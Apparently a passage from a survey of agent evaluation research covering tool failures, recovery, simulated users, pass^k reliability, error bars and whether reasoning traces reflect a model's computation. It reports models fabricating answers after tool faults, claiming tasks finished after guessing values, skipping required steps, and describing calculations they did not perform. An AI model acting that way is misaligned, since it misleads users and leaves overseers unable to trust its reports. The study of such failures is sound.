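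An error message doesn't always prevent fabrication in longer tasks. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks with real files and databases and caused one of nine faults in each run. The models could look for another way to get the answer. Across 2,100 runs, they recovered and answered correctly in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. When the system denied permission to read a file, they still fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs.

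The worst fault was partial data, at 38.3%. In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a table, and the model reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. Half a table can look complete, whereas the cut-off replies in the bank-account test caused little trouble because the value was visibly missing.

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% versus 5.5%). A score that counts only correct answers would hide most of this difference.

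The researchers added a monitor that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tools' outputs or followed from them. After an error, a second language model also watched for other mistakes. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrication fell to 10.8%. With partial data, however, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, because a sum of half the rows does follow from the tool's output and so passes the check. A count of the expected rows would be a better safeguard in that case.

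### Recovering from errors

To recover from a fault, a model has to notice it, change its plan and still finish the task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured these steps separately for six models on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Each faulty run had one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input or a plausible wrong value.

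The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated service in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched 59.6% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%. Without the fault-free baseline, a tester who compared each faulty run with a single normal run would have blamed the timeout for the mismatch in about 40% of runs.

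Wrong values hardly affected this measure either, at 60.4%. But the measure compares final states, so it misses any false number that the model reports only to the user.

Models that reason at length before acting did not recover more often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but noticed problems 9.3 points less often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, so these results may not hold generally.

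*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The model had to read some files, create one issue (a task report), write a longer report and verify the result. The grader checked both the final state and whether the model had taken the required steps. In 318 of 1,879 graded runs, the final state was right but the run still failed, and in 311 of these the model had skipped required reading. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so a model could produce both without reading the files.

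The main experiment compared giving models advice on what to do next with giving them a neutral message that offered one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 points and had no clear effect on GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1. In all 20 runs where GPT-4o mini failed with advice and succeeded without it, GitLab had appeared to refuse requests for one or five seconds. The model could have tried again, but it stopped and reported that it was blocked. This may be because the advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked.

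In a separate experiment, the advice also hurt a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It turned 17 successes into failures, all during bursts of server errors, and turned no failures into successes. With a revised policy and a neutral message, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable task with a known outcome. Those tasks are now too easy to distinguish between leading models, at least when the harness handles simple retries.

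More specific help can work better. *ToolMaze* tests models on tasks where they can use alternative tools when one fails. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), success on it across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1% when a monitor attached a note to each faulty result, naming what was wrong and which tools could help. Some harnesses also retry for the model. For example, an add-on for Google's agent framework repeats a failed call up to three times with guidance. Testers should switch off such features or record what they do, because otherwise they may credit the model with a recovery made by the harness.

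## Adding a user who replies

In the tests described so far, the model usually gets one complete request and then works alone with its tools. Real conversations often go on longer because people leave out details, correct mistakes or ask for something more once they see the first answer. About 73% of the 94,000 shared ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues examined had more than one turn. Many tests therefore add a user who replies.

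The user is usually a language model because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. People took an average of 96 seconds to write each comment for MINT, which comes to about $90 per 100 comments at average American wages. A full MINT run with GPT-4 writing the comments costs about $100, roughly 7% of the price with people.

### The teacher in MINT

In MINT's second version, GPT-4 comments on every turn, usually without seeing the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at T = 5 with and without these comments.

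| Model | No comments | With comments | Gain | Gain on household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B instruct | 8.7 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 45.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 36.2 | 51.4 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| claude-2 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 10.1 | 26.9 |
| Lemur-70B instruct | 37.0 | 43.7 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| claude-instant-1 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B RLHF | 7.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| gpt-4 | 69.5 | 68.8 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

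Every model except gpt-4 improved, by 1.7 to 17.2 points. Much of the gain came from the household tasks. With comments, claude-2 completed 55 of them instead of 19, which cut claude-instant-1's overall lead from 6.0 points to 2.4.

Wang and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of how well a model uses feedback. But GPT-4 was a much better solver than any of the other models, so its comments could contain part of the solution. In the cubic-equation run, its feedback included the number gpt-3.5-turbo needed to use. A model that copies such a hint gets the same credit as one that understands its mistake. The result for gpt-4 fits this explanation, since its feedback came from a model no more capable than itself. Its loss of 0.7 points is only about four tasks and could easily be chance.

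The researchers also varied the comments that gpt-3.5-turbo received:

| GPT-4's comments | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Text after every turn | +15.1 |
| Text after every turn, written with the correct solution in view | +11.4 |
| Text only when the model proposes an answer | +4.1 |
| Only "good" or "bad" after every turn | +2.7 |

Most of the benefit therefore depended on detailed, frequent advice. The standard error of each change is nearly 3 points if the runs are independent, so the two smallest gains may be due to chance.

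Showing GPT-4 the solution made its comments more useful for reasoning and coding, but on household tasks it changed their effect from a gain of 24.6 points to a loss of 9.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gave confusing advice when the model being tested had started on a different approach from the stored solution.

### Can a weak solver give good advice?

Wang and colleagues then kept gpt-3.5-turbo as the student and changed the teacher. CodeLLaMA-34B instruct scored 19.1 points lower than the student at solving tasks, but its feedback raised the student's score by 3.2 points. A version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a longer context scored 4.1 points higher than the student, but its feedback lowered the student's score by 10.4 points. They conclude that the ability to solve tasks may be unrelated to the ability to give feedback.

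The evidence that advice can harm is stronger than the evidence that a weak solver can give useful advice. The 3.2-point gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the researchers tried seven teachers, so one such gain is unsurprising. GPT-4 was the only teacher that clearly helped. The 10.4-point loss and the 14.0-point loss with LLaMA-2-70B RLHF as the teacher are both too large to be plausibly due to chance.

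### Comparing GPT-4's comments with human ones

To check whether GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a person, the researchers took 113 traces and cut each off at a random turn. Two people wrote the next comment, and two others compared it with GPT-4's. They judged GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, equally helpful in 36.3%, and less helpful in 8.8%.

When gpt-3.5-turbo continued the 113 traces from these points, it solved 33.6% of the tasks after a comment from GPT-4 and 32.7% after a comment from a human, a difference of one task.

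This is good evidence that GPT-4 can write a comment as useful as one from a hired annotator who is trying to help. An ordinary user may not understand the problem and is unlikely to comment carefully on every turn, and the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 behaves like that. It also covered only single comments, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would behave like a person throughout a conversation.

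### Three requests in a row

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests conversations in which the user makes several requests. Each of its 2,620 problems starts with a deliberately vague request, such as asking when the next "big game" is. The simulated user knows that this means a Lakers basketball game in October, but says so only if the model asks. After the model answers, the simulated user makes two more requests that build on the conversation. On average, the model can choose from 26.5 operations, such as looking up a team's schedule.

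A judge model scores each request separately. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human ones (a kappa of 0.68).

| Model | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 33.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5 | 36.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3 | 26.0 | 17.8 |

Even the best model completed fewer than two conversations in five. The last column shows how often a model would resolve all three requests if success on one had no bearing on the others. For Claude Opus 4.8, that is

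0.696 × 0.696 × 0.696 = 0.337.

The actual figure is about six points higher, so successes cluster in the same conversations. Differences in difficulty between conversations could produce this pattern. If Claude resolved 87% of requests in half of the conversations and 52% in the other half, it would average just under 70% per request. It would complete about 66% of the easier conversations and 14% of the harder ones, or 40% overall. Another possible cause, suggested by Gholami and colleagues, is that a model tends to keep succeeding once it finds the right tool and context early. The scores don't show which cause matters more.

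All nine models did worse on both later requests than on the first. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request, 65.4% on the second and 68.6% on the third. However, the judge sees only the tool results for the current request, so it may treat a fact as invented when the model correctly reused it from an earlier lookup. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured how much of the decline this explains.

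### Models that don't ask

The multi-turn tasks in MultiVerse test whether a model notices that only the user can supply some of the information. In one example, a woman wants to change the time of a family dinner, but none of the connected services has a record of her preferred time. The simulated user gives the time when asked directly and declines to answer questions about anything else.

The prompt told the models to search the services first and ask the user for whatever was missing, but Yang and colleagues found that 29.5% of attempts ended without the model consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. When the model succeeded without consulting the user, it had usually guessed the right value or found a clue to it.

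GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only 47.7%. However, a model can message the user without asking for the missing information. In a sample of 30 first messages, Claude Fable 5 asked for it in only 22. In some of the others, the model reported that the task was finished although it had guessed a value.

The 29.5% figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because annotators deliberately made the need to consult the user the difficult part of these tasks.

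*AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes what can go wrong even when a model asks the user a question. The question may be too vague for the user to give a useful answer. The model may get a clear answer but then fail to apply a condition from the original request. If it asks several questions at once, it may match the replies to the wrong questions.

Some tasks also require the user to act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes telephone-support tasks in which the user has to change settings on a phone while the model gives instructions. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points lower on these tasks than when the model controlled everything itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. In the version without a user, the model also received a written summary of the problem, so poor communication may not explain the whole difference.

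### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The model under test, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a highest success rate of 77.8%.

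The simulated customers were easier to work with than people were, because they gave more details at once and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers tried a prompt that described how people behave, some of the simulator's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

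The choice of simulator can also change a score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the tested model and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also recruited people in four countries to try 18 of the tasks. In the United States, GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal this gap.

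GPT-4o failed three of the tasks in all five runs with a simulated user, but succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with American users. Part of this difference is probably a selection effect, because the researchers chose these tasks for their scores in those same five runs. Tasks picked for an unusually low score tend to score higher on another try, even with the same user.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

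A simulated user can lose track of its goal, add a condition that isn't part of the task, or give up too soon. The grader records only that the task failed and counts the failure against the tested model.

Barres and colleagues had annotators look for the simulated user's errors in conversations between two copies of GPT-4.1. The user made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. Many were harmless, but 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones contained an error serious enough to prevent success. Even a perfect model could therefore score only about 87% on airline tasks and 88% on retail tasks.

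How the tested model writes can affect how many mistakes the simulator makes. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulators long booking plans, such as trying Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. In one run, the simulator skipped to Friday after Monday failed. As the simulator, Qwen3-235B followed the whole plan correctly in 62.8% of runs when the assistant named only the task and whether it had succeeded. This rose to 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of each attempt, because the simulator no longer had to keep track of them. A test with such a simulator could therefore penalise a model for giving brief answers.

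Human users make mistakes too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A good assistant should handle some human confusion, so removing every user error would make a test less realistic. But the participants were acting out written instructions and may have made some errors by misreading them, which a customer with a real problem wouldn't do.

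### Making simulated users more reliable

One remedy is to give the simulator less to do. MultiVerse's simulated user only answers questions about a few hidden facts, and reviewers found no breach of its rules in 97 of 100 conversations. In Barres and colleagues' telephone tasks, where the user's tools limit what it can do, serious errors fell to 6%. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports serious errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL*, changing the simulator's model made little difference, and one measure of GPT-5.5's success had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulators. But tests with a user who only answers direct questions can't measure how a model handles someone who changes their mind or loses patience.

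Teja and colleagues instead had the simulator keep notes on what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. Across five styles of assistant, Qwen3-235B's average rate of following the plan rose from 80.0% to 93.5%, and the differences between styles nearly disappeared. The notes have to include the result of each attempt, because when they listed only the options tried and remaining, the simulator often booked a taxi and then kept asking for other cars. Keeping notes lowered the smallest model's rate from 25.2% to 16.8%.

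Before the tested model sees a message in ToolTurns, the model simulating the user checks its draft for 11 kinds of fault, including repetition and ignoring what the assistant said, and rewrites the message if it finds any. In a trial on 1,272 drafts, it rewrote 536. A separate set of fixed rules detected 335 faults in those drafts and 197 in the rewrites. People who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite in 76 of 120 pairs. They preferred it about three-quarters of the time when the draft had ignored the context or failed to move the conversation forward, but their preference was close to chance when the only fault found was formulaic wording.

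A language model is a poor judge of whether a simulated user is realistic. GPT-4o-mini gave ToolTurns' simulator 0.77 for realism and human-written dialogues 0.61, even after the researchers removed the one-line examples. The human dialogues were shorter and came from a different setting, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a measure that rates a simulation as more realistic than people isn't evidence that the simulation is good enough.

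Natural-sounding language doesn't guarantee realistic results either. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several ways of giving a simulator a human-like personality. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator, the success rate with a plain prompt differed by 21 points from the rate with real people. Two existing methods made the simulator sound more human but increased the gap to more than 30 points. The researchers' own method reduced it to 12. They recommend comparing both the success rate and the causes of failure with those from real conversations.

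*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. General assistants usually stick to the task but sound artificial, while most models trained to imitate users sound natural but stray from the task. The paper's small model, UserLM-2.0, produces 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its conversations are still clearly less natural than real ones.

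Testers can also check their measures by planting errors. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated versions of 351 real sessions. They found that a measure covering only one level of a conversation can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal or ignores a condition.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the models rank in the same order. That set can't be very small, because if two models succeed about 60% of the time, it takes roughly 190 human conversations with each model for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error.

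## Repeating runs to measure reliability

A tester who runs each task once can't tell a model that solves the same half of the tasks every time, and only those, from one that has an even chance on every task. Both might solve five out of ten. Over three runs, the first model would solve the same 50% of the tasks each time. The second would, on average, solve 87.5% of the tasks at least once but only 12.5% all three times.

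Results vary between runs because the harness usually picks each token partly at random, and a different word early in a run can lead to a different search or different code. A simulated user adds further variation.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If a model has a chance p of solving a task and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The tester doesn't know p, but can run the task n times and count the successes, c. The usual estimates are

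pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of all such choices in which every run succeeded. The first subtracts from 1 the share in which every run failed.

The same runs can score very differently on pass^k and pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds in seven runs out of ten, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. At least one run succeeded in 119 of them, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%.

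A simpler estimate of pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%, but this method overestimates on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, (c/10)³ averages 16.3% over many sets of ten runs, although the true pass^3 is 12.5%. The counting formula averages exactly 12.5%, but it gives zero whenever c is smaller than k, so it can't distinguish between weak models when k is large.

For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the estimate for each task and then averages the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k would be a mistake, because that treats all tasks as equally hard. It would give both models in the opening example a pass^3 of 12.5%.

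### τ-bench and the origin of pass^k

Researchers first used pass@k for programming tasks, where unit tests can pick out a program that works. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, where a company needs the model to handle the same request correctly every time.

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The tested model gets a written company policy and tools for reading and changing the database (15 for the shop and 13 for the airline). In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks how much each would save. A run passes only if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the model's messages contain both amounts,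 54.04 and 41.64.

Each task must allow only one correct outcome. Otherwise, a customer who chose differently in two runs would make the model look inconsistent. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran each shop task at least 40 times with gpt-4-turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed. Later reviewers still found many faults, mostly in the airline tasks.

The best model at the time, gpt-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was below 25%. Removing the policy from its prompt lowered its score by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the shop tasks. Common sense was often enough to solve the shop tasks, so passing one is weak evidence that a model followed the written rules.

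### Twenty runs of each task in Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of the same kind. Its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations: an electronics shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. A simulated user answers the model's questions but doesn't volunteer information.

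Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a guest wants a quiet room. The model has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right code. The grader compares the whole database with the expected final state, so it rejects both missing and extra changes. A judge model also checks the final message in 30 tasks, including this one, but nothing checks what the model tells the user in the other 477.

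Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on pass@1 but 47.53% on pass^20, and Kimi-K3 scored 57.37% and 17.60%. The table shows how many tasks five of the models solved always, sometimes or never.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
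| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 runs. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not have solved any task in all 20 runs. It got the same result in every run on 68% of tasks, so it either reliably solves or reliably fails most of them. Tasks also vary in difficulty for Kimi-K3, but it got mixed results on 80% of them.

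GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would get almost the same score in a single run. Over repeated runs, Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved in every run. GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice for a company that wants refunds handled without human supervision, if the company could identify the kinds of request that the model always fails.

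The published pass^20 figures aren't quite comparable because they were calculated in different ways. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, 241 out of 507. Kimi-K3's 17.60% comes from a simpler estimate, (c/20)^20, where c is the number of successful runs, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 36% instead of zero. Counting only tasks solved in all 20 runs, Kimi-K3's figure is 13.4%. The same difference explains why Microsoft gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25% and the paper gives 30.62%.

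A high k also magnifies the effect of faults in the test. Li and colleagues count a run as a failure if the model's provider returns an error that retries don't fix. If that happened in 1% of runs, even a perfect model would have a pass^20 of 82%. Mistakes by the simulated user or a judge model have the same effect, so testers should measure these error rates before they attribute a low pass^k to the model.

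### Three runs of each task in E-Bench

Even three runs can reveal considerable inconsistency. To write an E-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed records in a database it had full access to, and the software saved those changes as the correct result. The request gives the rule for finding the records to change but doesn't list them. Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of three models with the same access, including Claude Opus 4.7, made matching changes. They also dropped tasks that a weak model solved easily.

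In the version without code, Kimi-K3 had an average success rate of 73.79%, a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@3 would have been 98.2% and its pass^3 40.2%. So its successes cluster on particular tasks, as successes in ToolTurns cluster in particular conversations. But on 93 of the 323 tasks, it still succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

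Measuring consistency can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher average than Grok 4.5 (68.8% against 66.1%) but a slightly lower pass^3 (50.8% against 52.3%). Adding a code interpreter raised pass^3 for every model, but none exceeded 68.66%.

### Error bars

A benchmark's tasks are only a sample of the tasks that people might set, so a different sample would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the size of this uncertainty. With one run of each of n tasks and a success rate s, the standard error is

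SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 66.5% on 507 tasks, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 62% to 71%.

Claude Opus 5's 20 runs of each task produced 10,140 results. Using 10,140 as the sample size in the formula would give a standard error of 0.47 points, which is far too small, because 20 attempts at the quiet-room task provide almost no evidence about how the model handles a disputed insurance claim. Li and colleagues calculated the error across tasks and got 1.91 points, only slightly less than the 2.1 points for a single run. The extra runs helped more for Kimi-K3, whose results varied more from run to run, reducing the standard error from about 2.2 points to 1.55.

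Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If V is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task, then

SE² = (V + W/K) / n.

Extra runs reduce only the second term. When the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. In that case, running each task four times instead of once makes the error bar 29% shorter, and no number of runs can make it more than 42% shorter. Running four times as many tasks once each would halve the error bar. A tester who wants a precise average should therefore spend money on new tasks, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs.

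The simple formula for the standard error can give too small a value when tasks are related. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large. The tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench share five organisations, and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.7% at the shop but 50.0% at the hotel group. If the five were a random sample of organisations, the standard error of the model's average score would be about 5 points. Five organisations are too few for a good estimate, but the published error bar is clearly too short for predicting how the model would do at a sixth.

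When two models attempt the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. The same tasks are usually hard for both models, so much of the uncertainty cancels out. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points on pass@1. The standard error of that lead is 2.5 points if the two models' scores are uncorrelated and about 1.8 if their correlation is 0.5, so the lead could easily be due to chance in either case. The difference in how many tasks they solved every time, 241 against 128, is much too large to be due to chance.

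Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, unless the model will also run at that temperature in use. Temperature controls how often the harness picks a less likely token. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right varies across questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. It averages 67% at normal temperature. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so its score rises to 75%, but this doesn't show how it behaves at the normal setting.

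### Princeton's reliability study

pass^k covers one aspect of reliability, namely whether a model succeeds again under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, in the Princeton group that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), took a wider definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's 165 public questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They measured four dimensions.

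| Dimension | What they measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same result, similar actions and a similar cost | five runs of each task |
| Robustness | how much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data format or a reworded request | accuracy in the altered runs divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | whether the model's confidence matches its results | the model rates its confidence after each run |
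| Safety | how often the model breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | a judge model reads the trace and rates each violation |

The researchers score the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so a model that never solves any task gets a perfect consistency score. To compare the actions in two runs, the researchers measure how often each kind of action occurs and the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other.

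Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help users decide which answers to check. The overall predictability score, which combines both parts, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

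The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA.

The parts of the score behaved differently:

- Models that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.
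- Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats but varied widely in how much a reworded request affected them. The planted faults were mostly visible ones, such as timeouts, which models handle better than plausible wrong values.
- Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse there than older ones.
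- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, attributes this to the larger models' wider choice of solutions. That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

Accuracy and reliability are scored on different scales, so comparing their growth isn't entirely fair. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to rise. But the predictability score partly reflects accuracy. A model that solves half its tasks and always reports 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that solves 90% and always reports 90% scores 0.91. Rising accuracy should have raised the reliability score, so its slow growth is more striking. The low consistency of results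 is the firmest part of the finding, and it doesn't depend on how the researchers combined their measures.

The newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, may not follow this pattern, but neither is among the 15 models. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of tasks, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82, although GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 3.6 points lower. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. This is only one benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra is more consistent partly because it fails some tasks every time.

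### When retries are enough

Inconsistency matters less if someone can recognise a right answer. A programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. Pass@k is then the more useful measure, and Kimi-K3, which solved 94% of the ThinkingBox-Bench tasks at least once, would be a better choice than Claude Opus 5, which solved 79%.

How well this works depends mainly on the checker. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that the checker accepts every right result and a share f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts a result, that result is right with probability

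p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.57 and a checker that accepts 5% of wrong results, the final result is right 96% of the time. A superficial check helps much less. Li and colleagues looked at nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the run had ended normally, the model had called a tool that changes records, and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. A checker that looked only for these signs would raise the share of correct final results from 57% to only 66%. Even 66% is optimistic, because the formula assumes that every task is equally hard.

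Retries also can't help with tasks that a model always fails, such as the 106 that Claude Opus 5 never solved. Taking the most common of several answers doesn't require a checker, but it fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a checker if it distinguishes poorly between right and wrong answers, as it does for some of the newest models on GAIA.

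Actions are harder to retry than answers. In 43% of the failed runs, the model made an unwanted extra change to the database, such as adding a duplicate record. The benchmark gives every attempt a clean copy, but on a real hotel's system, a second attempt would start with the first one's mistakes still in the database. A company could run each attempt on a copy and apply only the one that passes, though it would still need a good way to tell which one that is. It also can't ask a customer to repeat the same conversation five times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues left out methods in which a model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

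The checker is often a person. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful with such review but unacceptable if it issues refunds without it. The benefit of review depends on how long it takes. Checking a short function against its tests takes seconds, while checking a refund may require someone to look up the order, the payment and the policy, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

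## Reading the trace as an explanation

A person who reviews a refund or a calculation before it takes effect usually starts with the trace. Each tool call and its observation record what happened in an external program, which the reviewer can run again. The model writes the reasoning text around them, and that text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Arithmetic inside and outside the model

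Anyone can repeat the calculator call in the museum run and get the same total, and can find the visitor figure in the search result before it. If the model had written the total straight into its answer, a reader could still check the total but couldn't see how the model got it, and asking the model wouldn't help much.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed. Researchers followed the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations,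 but had to develop its own way of doing it.

That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be wrong too. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signs of the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Their method captures only part of what the model computes, so they may have missed the calculation. In 2025, it also took a few hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a reader can rerun a cosine in Python in seconds.

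### Christiano's argument for readable steps

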